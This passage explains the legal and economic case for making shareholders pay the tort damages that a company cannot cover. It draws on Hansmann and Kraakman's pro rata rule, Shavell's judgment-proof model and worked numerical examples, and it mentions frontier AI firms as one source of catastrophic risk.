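# Unlimited shareholder liability for catastrophic corporate torts

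## Limited liability and harms larger than a company can pay for

Unlimited shareholder liability for corporate torts is a proposed rule that would make a company's shareholders pay, out of their own wealth, for wrongful harm that the company has caused and cannot pay for itself. It would replace part of limited liability, under which shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but owe nothing more for its debts or harms. Limited liability has been the prevailing rule in the United States and elsewhere for more than a century. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that the usual defences of limited liability do not hold for torts, and proposed that each shareholder should owe a part of the unpaid damages in proportion to her holding. They thought that much depended on empirical questions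 that the available evidence could not answer, and concluded only that the burden of justification now lay with the defenders of limited liability.

Hansmann and Kraakman had in mind oil spills, toxic releases, hazardous products and workplace carcinogens. *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki 2026) adds artificial intelligence, cyber-warfare and virus laboratories. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) deals with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As reference points for the damage a catastrophe can do, it gives an estimated $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. No company could pay the larger sum. Victims bear whatever a company cannot pay. Because the company does not bear the full cost of the harm, it has too little incentive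 to avoid it, a problem economists call underdeterrence.

### Shares, subsidiaries and torts

A company can own property, borrow money and answer lawsuits in its own name. Investors fund it by buying shares, which make them part owners and entitle them to part of any profits it pays out as dividends. If an investor pays $10,000 for shares in a company that later fails with debts of $1 billion, she loses the $10,000, but the creditors have no claim on her house or savings. Members of an ordinary partnership don't have this protection, and any one of them may have to pay the partnership's whole debt.

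A shareholder can itself be a company. A company that owns another is called its parent, and the company it owns is its subsidiary. Limited liability protects a parent just as it protects a small investor, even when the parent holds every share and makes every important decision. Courts sometimes hold shareholders liable for their company's debts, which lawyers call veil piercing, but only in exceptional cases. LoPucki points out that courts don't pierce the veil merely because the owners put too little capital into the company.

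A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligent injury, for which the victim can claim damages. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Economists usually define that standard as the level of care that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). Damages compensate victims and give people a reason to be careful. A company that must pay for all the harm it does will buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

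That reasoning holds only if the company can pay, and American law does little to ensure that it can. States commonly require car owners to carry liability insurance and employers to insure against injuries to their workers. But according to LoPucki, no generally applicable law requires a company to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance, so "tort liability is optional" for the owners of companies.

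### Why lenders can charge for the risk and victims cannot

A failed company leaves both its lenders and its victims unpaid, but the lenders agreed to take that risk. If a bank lends $100 million for a year to a company with a 2% chance of failing and repaying nothing, about $2 million of extra interest compensates the bank for that chance. The bank can also take collateral, forbid the company to pay large dividends while the loan is outstanding, or ask the owners for a personal guarantee. The owners have reason to accept such terms because lenders charge less interest on safer loans.

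Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore keep limited liability for debts that arise from contracts. In their view, the creditors of a small business may be better able to absorb a loss than its owner, and a large company can place one line of business in a subsidiary so that a lender has to examine only that business. Where these advantages are absent, the parties can agree to something else. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, calls limited liability for contract debts uncontroversial for this reason.

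A family living downwind of a chemical plant cannot inspect the company's accounts before a leak, refuse to deal with the company, or demand payment for bearing the risk that the company will be unable to compensate it. The family is an involuntary creditor, someone who is owed money by a company but never agreed to deal with it on those terms. The owners alone decide how much property will be available to pay the family's claim. Simkovic compares the result to insurance for which investors pay no premium.

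Some victims fall between the two groups. Workers and customers have contracts with the company that injures them, but they may not have known of the hazard when they agreed to those contracts. Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether people in the victim's position could assess the risk beforehand and decline a bad deal. A worker who knowingly takes a dangerous job for higher pay resembles a lender, but a worker whose employer conceals that the factory's dust causes cancer does not. Hansmann and Kraakman would let the courts draw the line, since they already draw a similar one when deciding whether to enforce a customer's waiver of a warranty.

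### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company is judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay the damages a court may award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) formally analyzes how this affects the incentive to take care.

In Shavell's model a potential injurer chooses a level of care x, measured by its cost. An accident then happens with probability p(x). More care makes an accident less likely, though each further dollar of care helps less than the one before. An accident causes harm H, and the injurer has assets A. (The letters H and A replace Shavell's own symbols.) The cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm, so society wants to minimise

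x + p(x)H.

At the minimum, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. Under strict liability a company with enough assets faces the same sum and makes the same choice. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If it cares only about its average costs, it minimises

x + p(x)·min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. When A is below H, each reduction in the probability of an accident is worth less to the company than to society, and the company stops spending on care too soon. Shavell shows that care rises with the injurer's assets, and that an injurer with very few assets takes no care at all.

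Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a plant where an accident would cause $10 billion of harm. The probability of an accident is 1%, and a $20 million safety measure would cut it to 0.5%. The measure would reduce expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, so its benefit to society exceeds its cost. But because the company can lose at most $1 billion, its own expected payment would fall only from $10 million to $5 million. It declines the measure because spending $20 million would save it only $5 million.

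A richer company would decide differently, as would some companies under the negligence rule. Negligence gives a stronger incentive because a company that takes the required care avoids liability altogether, whereas under strict liability, taking care only makes liability less likely. In the example, the required care would include the measure, since its benefit to society exceeds its cost. A company with $1 billion that installs it therefore saves its entire expected payment of $10 million, but this is still less than the measure's $20 million cost.

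| Company's assets | Saving to the company under strict liability | Installs the $20 million measure? | Saving to the company under negligence | Installs the $20 million measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | No | $10 million | No |
| $3 billion | $15 million | No | $30 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | $50 million | Yes | $100 million | Yes |

With these numbers, the company will install the measure under strict liability only if it has more than $4 billion in assets, and under negligence only if it has more than $2 billion. Negligence has this advantage only if a court can find out what care the company took and what care it should have taken. This may be hard for new technologies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harms from AI systems as difficult to trace to particular design choices, partly because developers do not publish full information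 about how they manage risk.

Like Shavell's model, the example assumes that taking care does not reduce the company's assets. If care costs money, as Shavell acknowledges, the company can pay at most A − x after an accident, here $980 million, and the measure saves it $5.1 million instead of $5 million. The example also assumes that the company is indifferent to risk. Someone whose whole fortune is in one business may fear ruin enough to take more care than the formula predicts, and Hansmann and Kraakman accept that limited liability can do less damage in such a case. They consider risk indifference a reasonable assumption for a parent company and for a company with many diversified shareholders.

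A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to avoid dangerous activities, as well as too little reason to take care. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility itself can lose at most $100 million. In the $10 billion example above, if the plant earns $30 million before accident costs, the company expects to keep $20 million, while society expects to lose $70 million. Even with the safety measure, society would expect to lose $40 million, so it would be best not to build the plant. A negligence rule does not solve this problem, because a company that takes due care pays nothing under it, even if it could pay for everything. Others bear the expected harm that remains.

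A company of this kind also won't willingly insure itself in full. An insurer charging only for expected losses would charge $100 million to cover the whole $10 billion. Without insurance the company expects to pay $10 million, so the other $90 million of the premium would protect the victims, not the company. Shavell finds that an injurer that is indifferent to risk and cannot cover the harm buys no insurance, and that a more cautious one buys it only if its assets exceed a certain level. The coverage businesses chose around the time of the 1991 proposal fits this pattern. An underwriter at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that about two-thirds of its 350,000 policies for ordinary businesses had limits of roughly $500,000 or less per accident.

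Sometimes insurance for harms this large may not exist. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, warned in the prospectus for its 2026 share offering that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company also disclosed that its own policy might not be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

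### Hazardous industries, company size, debt and dissolution

Shavell's model takes the company's assets as given, but in practice the owners choose them. Hansmann and Kraakman describe several ways limited liability distorts this choice and others.

If many investors reason as the owners of the $30 million plant do, they will invest too much in hazardous industries. Shares in a dangerous business can be worth buying even if the business destroys more value than it creates, because people who own no shares in it bear part of its costs.

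Limited liability can make each company too small or too large. Suppose a taxi company has two cabs worth $50,000 each, in a town where a bad accident does $200,000 of damage. A third cab would cause some further accidents, and their victims would bear part of the cost, which encourages the owner to expand. But the new cab would also add $50,000 to what the victim of an accident involving either of the old cabs could seize, which discourages her. Hansmann and Kraakman expect the second effect to prevail where accidents are fairly likely and the damage does not greatly exceed the company's value. Each taxi company is then too small, although the town has too many companies and too many cabs. A company that runs a small risk of a disaster may instead grow too large if the chance of disaster rises faster than its output, since it has little more to lose by growing. Their example is a company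 that risks an accident like the one in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. An owner who can divide a business into separate companies at no cost need not keep it small, because she can put each cab into its own company.

Borrowing lowers the owners' stake further. In an American bankruptcy, lenders who hold collateral are paid before tort victims, who share what remains with the other creditors. Suppose the company with $1 billion of assets has financed $800 million with a secured loan. After the accident, the lender takes its $800 million and the victims get $200 million. The safety measure, which saved the owners $5 million when they had supplied all the money, now saves them $1 million. The lender has little reason to object to the danger, because it will recover its money either way. Companies in hazardous industries therefore have an incentive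 to borrow more than they otherwise would.

A large company can get much the same protection without borrowing by placing its dangerous work in a thin subsidiary, which has few assets compared with the harm it might do. In the usual sequence, as LoPucki describes it, the parent takes the subsidiary's profits out as dividends while nothing goes wrong, and abandons the subsidiary to the victims if there is a disaster. If no disaster comes, the subsidiary can run the same risk again the next year. Hansmann and Kraakman found that this was the dominant method in the tobacco and hazardous waste industries at the time. The tobacco company Philip Morris had said publicly that it set up its holding company partly to insulate each of its businesses from the liabilities of the others. The practice has a cost even when no accident happens, because a company that divides itself up to escape torts will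 probably form more subsidiaries, along different lines, than one that does so to suit its lenders.

The last of these distortions concerns harms that take years to appear. A company can sell its assets, distribute the money to its shareholders and dissolve before anyone knows that its product causes disease. When Hansmann and Kraakman wrote, Delaware law allowed claims for three years after dissolution, and the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state laws, allowed five. Many cancers take longer than that to develop. Victims who claimed in time could recover from the former shareholders no more than the shareholders had received in the liquidation. Courts have partly closed this gap by holding the buyer of a continuing business liable for the seller's torts, but this helps only if the business is worth more whole than in pieces. Otherwise, the owners can sell the machinery and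 land separately and have no need to consider harms that appear later.

### Why bankruptcies understate the problem

By 1991, torts had bankrupted few large, publicly traded companies. The main exception was asbestos liability, which had bankrupted eleven major companies since 1982. One of them, Johns-Manville, put most of its value, $1.7 billion, into a trust for the victims. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the outstanding claims were worth an estimated $6 billion. The rarity of such bankruptcies could mean that large companies can nearly always pay for the harm they cause, with asbestos as an unusual exception.

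Bankruptcies are a poor guide, because victims have good reason to settle before one happens. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a company with net assets of $3 billion that causes $10 billion of harm. Victims who sue can collect at most $3 billion, they may lose, and either way they face years of delay and heavy legal costs. If they have an 80% chance of winning, a trial is worth $2.4 billion to them before costs, so they are better off accepting an offer of $2.5 billion. The company then survives with $500 million, the victims bear $7.5 billion of the harm, and no bankruptcy is recorded. A company that foresees such a settlement has even less reason to take care than the formula implies, because it expects to pay $2.5 billion rather than $3 billion.

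Insurance limits reduce settlements in the same way. In another of their examples, a company with $10 million of assets that creditors can seize and $50 million of insurance causes $150 million of harm, and the victim has a two-thirds chance of winning in court. A trial is worth $40 million to the victim, so an offer of $45 million is attractive. If shareholders had to pay the rest of the damages, the trial would be worth $100 million and the victim would refuse anything less.

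How much this matters depends on the company and the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) observes that for companies with considerable assets, the judgment-proof problem is relevant only to large catastrophes, though it also cites strong evidence of the problem from environmental liability. Carney's survey *Limited Liability* (1998) reports the argument that mass torts commonly involve dangers nobody could foresee at the time, so greater liability would not have produced more care. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that some costs should stay with victims or their insurers, but they would have courts decide which ones through tort law, by asking who could have avoided or insured against the harm at the lowest cost. Limited liability is a crude substitute for that decision because it gives a company that dumps toxic waste on purpose the same protection as one that sold a product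 nobody could have known was dangerous.

The traditional defence of limited liability is that it encourages people to invest in risky businesses they do not run and cannot easily watch. Even if that is right, damages beyond the company's assets give it no further incentive to take care, so a remedy has to put something else at stake. One option is to make shareholders personally liable for the excess damages, the part of a tort judgment left unpaid after the company's assets and insurance run out. Another is to imprison the executives responsible, a threat that does not depend on how much the company owns.

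## What each shareholder would owe under the pro rata rule

Hansmann and Kraakman would charge each shareholder a sum, called an assessment, for her part of the excess damages:

assessment = fraction of the shares held × (damages − company assets and insurance available to victims).

Under pro rata liability, someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the damages the company cannot pay, and no more, even if other shareholders cannot pay their part. The only limit on that amount would be personal bankruptcy, which the proposal would keep so that individuals can still make a fresh start.

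Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) reply to one of their critics in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* with the example of an invented company, Union Carbicide, which runs an old chemical plant through a subsidiary. Gas from the plant kills 2,000 people and maims 8,000, and the courts award $10 billion. The subsidiary has $20 million and its parent $5 billion. With limited liability, the victims collect only the $20 million. Under the pro rata rule, the parent, as the subsidiary's only shareholder, owes the other $9.98 billion. It can pay $5 billion, which leaves $4.98 billion for the parent's own shareholders to pay. An investor whose shares were worth $50,000 owned one hundred-thousandth of the parent, so she loses the shares and owes a further $49,800.

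The assessment depends on how far the damages exceed the company's value. If they are twice that value, a shareholder owes about one dollar for each dollar her shares were worth; if they are five times that value, she owes four. Hansmann and Kraakman thought it unlikely that even a catastrophic judgment would exceed about five times a publicly traded company's value, though this figure was a rough guess. At that level, a small investor with $5,000 of her $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000, including the shares themselves, and a large institution with 0.2% of its assets in the company would lose 1% of them. In the earlier example, a company with $1 billion in assets has a plant that could do $10 billion of harm, or ten times its assets, so $5,000 of its shares could bring an assessment of $45,000.

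The owners of that company declined a $20 million safety measure because it would save them only $5 million. Under the pro rata rule they would bear the whole $10 billion of harm, so halving the 1% chance of an accident would save them $50 million. Someone who owns a tenth of the company would pay $2 million towards the measure and save $5 million, while someone who owns a thousandth would pay $20,000 and save $50,000. Large and small shareholders would therefore have the same reason to want the measure, as long as they can all pay their assessments and care only about average costs.

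### Pro rata against joint and several liability

Partners in an ordinary partnership face a harsher rule, joint and several liability, as do shareholders when a court pierces the corporate veil. Victims can demand all the unpaid damages from any one of them. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a hotel company in which a wealthy investor holds 5% of the shares and two hoteliers with little money hold the other 95%. A fire causes damages that exceed the company's assets by $200 million. The wealthy investor owes $10 million under the pro rata rule, but she may have to pay the full $200 million under joint and several liability.

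The choice of rule matters because the hoteliers cannot pay their $190 million. The pro rata rule leaves the victims to bear that amount, whereas joint and several liability shifts it to the wealthy investor. If the hoteliers were rich, an investor who had paid the $200 million could recover $190 million from them, and the rules would differ mainly in who had to collect the money.

The pro rata rule therefore gives up some deterrence as well as some compensation. A rich and a poor investor can still profit together from a business that does more harm than good, because nobody will collect the poor investor's part of the damages. In the bargain that Hansmann and Kraakman describe, the rich investor puts up 40% of the capital and receives 50% of the shares. The extra shares reward her for taking on liability for half of the excess damages, and give her part of what the pair gains by leaving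 the other half with the victims. Under joint and several liability she would face the entire loss, so she would gain nothing from having a poor partner. She would also have good reason to check the company's insurance, its safety and the other owners' wealth.

Checking other shareholders' wealth is a serious burden in a publicly traded company. If any shareholder may have to pay for the rest, each needs to know how rich the others are, and the answer changes whenever shares change hands. LoPucki points out that someone who had invested a few hundred dollars could be liable for billions. Under the pro rata rule, a shareholder's risk depends on her own holding and not on anyone else's wealth, which makes the rule much easier to combine with a stock market. Hansmann and Kraakman found the choice hard for small private companies, whose few owners can bargain with one another, but they chose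 the pro rata rule there too because they wanted one rule for all companies.

Hansmann and Kraakman wanted a single rule because owners would reorganise their companies to qualify for any exemption. If only wholly owned subsidiaries lost limited liability, a parent could keep it by selling 5% of each subsidiary to outsiders. A 1967 note in the *Yale Law Journal* had proposed unlimited liability for companies with 25 or fewer shareholders, and they predicted that such a law would produce many risky companies with 26 shareholders. They would extend their own rule to limited partnerships. They expected it to reach mainly parent companies and the owners of small private businesses, and only rarely the shareholders of a publicly traded company.

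Companies could also try to escape liability by raising money through something other than shares. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, would let courts treat convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for shares, as shares when a company seems to have used them for this purpose. They would attach no liability to options and similar contracts that outsiders write on the company's shares.

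### The liability date

Shares in a public company change hands every day, and years may pass between a harm and the assessment. The rule therefore needs a liability date to determine which shareholders owe the excess damages. A late date is easy to identify, but shareholders can see it coming and sell their shares first. Setting the date earlier makes this hard to do, though the date can then be hard to identify.

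Two simplified cases show the difference. In the first, modelled on asbestos, workers breathe a harmful dust from 1950 to 1970. The company's managers realise in 1973 that mass claims are coming, the first victims sue in 1975, and a court gives judgment in 1985. In the second, modelled on the Bhopal disaster, gas leaks on a Monday, the first victims sue that Friday, and judgment follows five years later. The last row of the table gives the result under Hansmann and Kraakman's proposed rule.

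| Liability date | Who owes for the dust | Who owes for the gas leak |
|---|---|---|
| When the harm occurs | Everyone who held shares at any time from 1950 to 1970 | Monday's shareholders |
| When victims file claims | The shareholders of 1975, and those of later years for later claims | Friday's shareholders |
| When the court gives judgment | The shareholders of 1985 | The shareholders five years later |
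| Information-based rule | The shareholders of 1973 | Monday's shareholders |

If the date the harm occurred determines which shareholders are liable, they can't escape liability by selling afterwards. This date works well for the gas leak. For the dust, a court would have to divide the damages among twenty years of shareholders, many of whom held their shares only briefly. Hansmann and Kraakman call this "an administrative nightmare". Anyone who had ever owned shares in the company could also never be free of liability for harms still undiscovered.

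If liability falls on whoever holds shares on the date of judgment, the court needs only a list of current shareholders. But shareholders would have years of warning before that date. Once it became clear that the claims would probably exceed the company's value, they could sell their shares, or even give them away, to people from whom nobody could collect.

The date on which claims are filed is a compromise between these dates. A shareholder who sells before any claim is filed owes nothing for harms that were undiscovered when she sold, and one who still holds shares on the filing date knows that she may owe something. But after the gas leak, shareholders would have from Monday to Friday to sell. In the dust case, the first few suits could lead many shareholders to sell because they expected thousands more. If a court later combined claims from different years into one trial, it would have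 to decide which victims could collect from which shareholders.

Hansmann and Kraakman therefore start from the filing of claims and move the date forward where necessary. Under their "information-based" rule, liability attaches to the shareholders at the earliest of three moments:

1. Victims file the claims.
2. The company's managers first become aware that such claims are highly probable.
3. The company dissolves without leaving a successor that has agreed to take over its liabilities.

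After the gas leak, managers would know almost at once that victims would sue, so shareholders who sold on Tuesday would still be liable. In the dust case, liability attaches in 1973, two years before the first suits. Shareholders who received the profits in the 1950s, while the harm was being done, owe nothing if they sold before 1973, while those who held the shares that year may owe a great deal for conduct that ended before they bought. Hansmann and Kraakman rely on the share price to correct for this, since buyers who suspect a hidden danger will pay less.

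The third trigger covers a company that closes before anyone discovers the danger. If the dust company had sold its machinery and dissolved in 1971, its shareholders at the time would owe the damages no matter when the disease appeared. Because these shareholders would be fully liable, courts would no longer need to hold the buyer of the business liable, and a buyer would take on the old liabilities only by agreeing to do so.

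The managers would normally set the date themselves. They would announce, perhaps with a court filing, that certain conduct was likely to lead to claims larger than the company's value, and accept responsibility for those claims on behalf of the current shareholders. Without an announcement, trading in the shares would probably collapse, because buyers could not tell whether they were taking on the liability. Securities law may also require the managers to disclose the danger. Shareholders would gain little from a delay, since a court would probably choose the earlier date anyway, and managers who delayed might breach their duty to the shareholders.

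If the managers announced nothing, or chose too late a date, the victims could ask a court to set one, either at a special hearing or when it combined many small claims into one case. The court's choice would often be somewhat arbitrary. Hansmann and Kraakman do not regard this as a drawback, provided that courts settle doubtful cases in favour of the earliest plausible date, so that shareholders gain nothing by selling early. The rule still depends on what the managers knew and when. A company that avoids studying its own hazards could delay the second trigger, and a court can correct for this only if it can tell from the records roughly when the danger should have been plain.

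LoPucki would go back further, to the time of the wrongful act. A company may sell a dangerous product decades before anyone falls ill, and LoPucki would hold liable whoever was in charge when it was sold. But this liability would fall only on those who control a business, and it is far easier to find out who controlled a company in 1950 than to trace every investor who owned a few of its shares.

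### Old and new shareholders

After the liability date, anyone can buy the company's shares without taking on the existing claims, which stay with the people who held shares on that date. Those shareholders may wait years while the company defends the suit. Under the procedure in the 1992 reply, the company alone argues about whether it is liable and for how much. A shareholder may contest only whether she held shares on the liability date or, in some cases, whether the company represented its shareholders adequately.

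She might prefer to pay a fixed sum at once to be rid of the risk. Insurers already sold retroactive insurance, which covers losses from an event that has already happened when the size or timing of the payments is still uncertain. The best-known example followed a fire at an MGM hotel. Hansmann and Kraakman expected a similar market for shareholders, in which an insurer would charge a premium now and pay any later assessment. A clear liability date would help such a market because the insurer would know whose liability it was covering.

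New shareholders can make the old shareholders' position worse. They might take control of the company and pay out its assets, which increases the excess damages the old shareholders owe. They may also have reason to refuse a good settlement. Suppose a company without debts is worth $5 billion, all its old shareholders have sold, and victims with a 50% chance of winning claim $10 billion. The victims offer to settle for $4.5 billion. A trial would cost the company and the old shareholders $5 billion on average, so together they would gain by settling. But the new shareholders can lose only the value of the company. A trial costs them $2.5 billion on average and the settlement costs them $4.5 billion, so they prefer to fight. If the company then loses, the old shareholders owe $5 billion that they would not have owed under the settlement.

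Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore require managers to prevent the new shareholders from exploiting the old ones. The simplest way would be to buy the company retroactive insurance soon after the liability date, so that money for the victims was secure whoever took control. This is practical only if the expected damages alone would not bankrupt the company. In the example, the insurance would cost at least $5 billion, which is all the company has. In such cases someone, perhaps a special committee independent of the managers, would have to negotiate solely for the old shareholders.

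### Creditors, funds and holding companies

The amount shareholders owe also depends on who is paid first when the company fails. Lenders with collateral already come before the victims, and Hansmann and Kraakman would put all other contract creditors ahead of the victims too.

Suppose the earlier company, with $1 billion of assets and an $800 million secured loan, also owes its suppliers $100 million and causes $10 billion of harm. Under the existing order, the lender takes $800 million, and the suppliers and victims share the other $200 million in proportion to their claims. The victims receive about $198 million and the suppliers about $2 million. Under the proposed order, the suppliers receive their full $100 million and the victims receive only $100 million from the company, but the shareholders owe the victims the remaining $9.9 billion. The victims are better off if they collect more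 than about 1% of that sum. If they collect nothing from the shareholders, they receive about half of what they would have received under the existing order.

This order of payment also removes the advantage of borrowing. If the company has no debts, its owners lose shares worth $1 billion and owe $9 billion. With the loan and the unpaid suppliers, they lose shares worth $100 million and owe $9.9 billion. The total is $10 billion either way, so a larger loan no longer shifts the harm to anyone else as long as the owners can pay.

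The order of payment would be a default that the company and its creditors could change. A bank well placed to monitor safety could agree to be paid after the victims in return for higher interest. Hansmann and Kraakman considered the opposite default, with victims paid first, and rejected it for two reasons. First, most small creditors can find out what a company already owes under its contracts but cannot easily estimate its future torts. Second, to change that default, managers would need the power to make shareholders personally liable for the company's contract debts, and it would be difficult to decide which shareholders were bound and how to notify them. The new order would apply only to loans made after the rule took effect, because existing lenders had set their interest rates under the old one.

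When investors own shares through a fund or another company, the proposed rule would pass liability up through each owner, as it did from the chemical plant to the parent and then to the parent's shareholders. The fund or holding company would pay its assessment first, and its own investors would owe something only if it could not pay in full. A large, diversified mutual fund could nearly always pay. But suppose a holding company's only asset is a 30% stake in the $1 billion company that causes $10 billion of harm. If the $1 billion company has no debts, the holding company would owe $2.7 billion that it does not have, and its own shareholders would become liable for that amount.

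Passing liability through a diversified pension fund to its members would make little practical difference, and Hansmann and Kraakman thought it simplest to stop liability at the fund. They saw a case for treating employee stock ownership plans differently, because such plans are undiversified and a company could use them to put its shares out of the victims' reach. They left open whether the investor or the broker should be liable when a broker holds shares in its own name for the investor.

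### Contracts, reduced damages and a delay

Limited liability would remain the default for contract debts, so the suppliers in the example could claim only against the company unless its shareholders had agreed to greater liability. Courts would normally decide by category of victim, rather than case by case, whether claims by injured workers or customers count as contract debts or torts.

The damages in the formula need not equal the full harm. Hansmann and Kraakman would let courts reduce an award when it would fall on people who are poorly placed to bear it. A parent company should generally receive no reduction for its subsidiary's torts. A family with most of its savings in one small business might receive a large one, because it fears ruin and a smaller award would be enough to deter it. Shareholders of a public company can spread their risks, so they would usually have a weaker case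 for a reduction, though a court might take account of an investor with an unusually large stake. Hansmann and Kraakman did not think this needed elaborate new law, because judges and juries would probably make such distinctions anyway from their own sense of fairness.

One objection to giving courts this freedom is that if they already tend to award too much against companies, limited liability at least sets a maximum. Without it, judges might look for wealthier defendants. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that this maximum depends on how much money the owners put into the company, so it protects some who should pay and fails to protect others who should not. If tort law is too broad, they would narrow it directly. They add that courts might become more careful if they could see that thousands of individuals would pay a large award. This is a guess about how judges behave, and they claim only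 that it is as plausible as the opposite guess.

The rule would take effect after a delay. The 1991 article suggests limiting it to claims that victims file at least two years after its adoption, so that investors can diversify and companies can buy more insurance. The statute in the invented Union Carbicide case covers only torts that companies commit at least five years after its enactment. The two versions differ greatly for harms that appear slowly. If a company exposed workers to a dangerous dust long before the law changed, and they sued ten years after the change, its shareholders would be liable under the 1991 version but not under the other. Limiting the rule to future torts gives investors fairer notice, but the rule might then have little effect on slow-developing diseases for decades.

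### A question of tort law

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that lawyers had wrongly treated limited liability for torts as a matter of company law, where the question is whether companies could still attract investors without it. They conclude that companies could, and that nothing about shares or companies therefore justifies a special exemption. That leaves tort law's ordinary question of who can avoid the harm or insure against it at the lowest cost. The answer may sometimes favour the shareholders, but it should not depend on whether the business is a company or a partnership.

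This view also leads Hansmann and Kraakman to favor applying the law of the place where the tort happens, because a company's home state can attract business by protecting shareholders at the expense of victims elsewhere. Their later paper, *The End of History for Corporate Law*, predicts that company law around the world will converge on similar and mostly efficient rules. It treats limited liability for torts as an inefficient exception, which legal systems share even though it lets shareholders leave the cost of torts to others.

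They took three arguments for limited liability seriously: shareholders might evade the new rule, one jurisdiction might be unable to enforce it while others kept limited liability, and courts might need a check on large awards. On the evidence available in 1991, they judged none strong enough to justify keeping limited liability for torts. But they did not claim to have proved their own rule better, and they asked defenders of limited liability for better reasons to keep it.

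The law professors Janet Cooper Alexander and Joseph Grundfest took up that challenge in 1992. Both focused on whether anyone could enforce the rule, Alexander within the United States and Grundfest across international capital markets. More than thirty years later, LoPucki sees much the same main difficulties. LoPucki thinks the pro rata rule solved the problems of joint and several liability, but that a large company's victims might need hundreds of thousands of lawsuits to collect, and that foreign companies with limited liability at home might end up holding the riskiest shares. Hansmann and Kraakman replied to Grundfest that the law could deal with such problems at some cost, but they left open whether the result would be worth it. They wrote that answering this would require comparing the full costs of the rule with those of doing nothing or of regulating dangerous products and processes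 directly.

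## How share prices and managers would respond

The traditional case for limited liability is mostly about the stock market. In 1985 a federal judge and a law professor, Easterbrook and Fischel, in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, argued that large companies depend on limited liability because their investors and managers are different people. Investors supply the money and bear the risk, while managers supply the skill. This arrangement has costs, because people who spend other people's money need watching. According to Easterbrook and Fischel, limited liability reduces these costs in six ways:

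1. Shareholders spend less on watching managers, because they have less to lose.
2. Shareholders don't need to watch one another, because nobody's risk depends on how rich the others are.
3. Shares change hands freely, so an outsider can buy a badly run company and replace its managers. The threat of a takeover keeps other managers efficient.
4. A share is worth the same to every buyer. It therefore has a single market price, which reflects what traders know about the company.
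5. Investors can spread their money over many companies without putting their whole fortune at risk in each.
6. Managers can accept any project that is worth more than it costs, even a risky one, because its failure will not ruin the shareholders.

They were comparing limited liability with something close to the partnership rule, since they warned that an investor could lose everything she owned if any one of her companies failed. That is true under joint and several liability. Under pro rata liability, some of the six advantages no longer favor limited liability and others are weaker, provided that victims can collect the assessments.

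### The value of a share to a rich and a poor investor

The company in the earlier example has $1 billion in assets, no debts, and a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. If it has a million shares, each is worth $1,000 without an accident and nothing after one, so under limited liability an investor who is indifferent to risk would pay $990 a share. After an accident, the excess damages are $9 billion, or $9,000 a share.

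One investor has $20,000 besides her share, and another has $500 million. Assume that under joint and several liability the victims would take everything either of them owns.

| Rule | Value of one share to the poorer investor | Value of one share to the richer investor |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $990 | $990 |
| Joint and several liability | $790 | About −$5 million |
| Pro rata liability | $900 | $900 |

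Under joint and several liability, the richer investor would refuse the share even as a gift, because it carries a 1% chance of losing $500 million. If she invested at all, she would want a large stake, because the first share puts her whole fortune at risk and further shares add nothing to what she can lose outside the company. If she owned a tenth of the company, the expected loss of $5 million would come to only $50 a share.

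Unlimited liability would also discourage takeovers. Easterbrook and Fischel point out that a buyer is typically much richer than the shareholders she buys from, so the shares would be worth less to her than to them. This would matter most when the company was in trouble and needed new owners.

Under pro rata liability both investors would pay $900. The price is $90 lower than under limited liability because it includes the expected harm to victims, which is the purpose of the rule. The law professor David Leebron compared the two rules in detail in 1991, and Carney lists a single share price among the advantages that Leebron and others found in pro rata liability. *Limited liability and shares' pricing* (Maggioni, 2011) reached the same conclusion using the capital asset pricing model, a standard way of valuing shares by how closely their returns follow the market's. Maggioni suggests that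 the prevalence of limited liability may have more to do with the cost of bankruptcy procedures. The history of nineteenth-century British banks is also consistent with this. *Does Limited Liability Matter?* (Acheson, Hickson and Turner, 2011) found that the liability rule seemed irrelevant to how easily bank shares traded.

An investor who cannot pay her full assessment is an exception. If the poorer investor bought ten shares, she would owe $90,000 after an accident but could pay only $20,000. Each share would then be worth $970 to her, compared with $900 to someone who can pay. Hansmann and Kraakman think this effect would be minor. They expect even a catastrophic judgment to ruin few shareholders of a large company, and an investor so exposed to one company might not value its shares more highly once she allowed for the risk.

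*Limitation of Liability and the Ownership Structure of the Firm* (Winton 1993) presents a model in which, if nobody can observe investors' wealth, only relatively poor investors end up holding shares that carry further liability. Checking shareholders' wealth and restricting sales can prevent this, but at a cost, and restricting sales undermines the free market in shares that the pro rata rule is partly meant to preserve.

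### Spreading the risk

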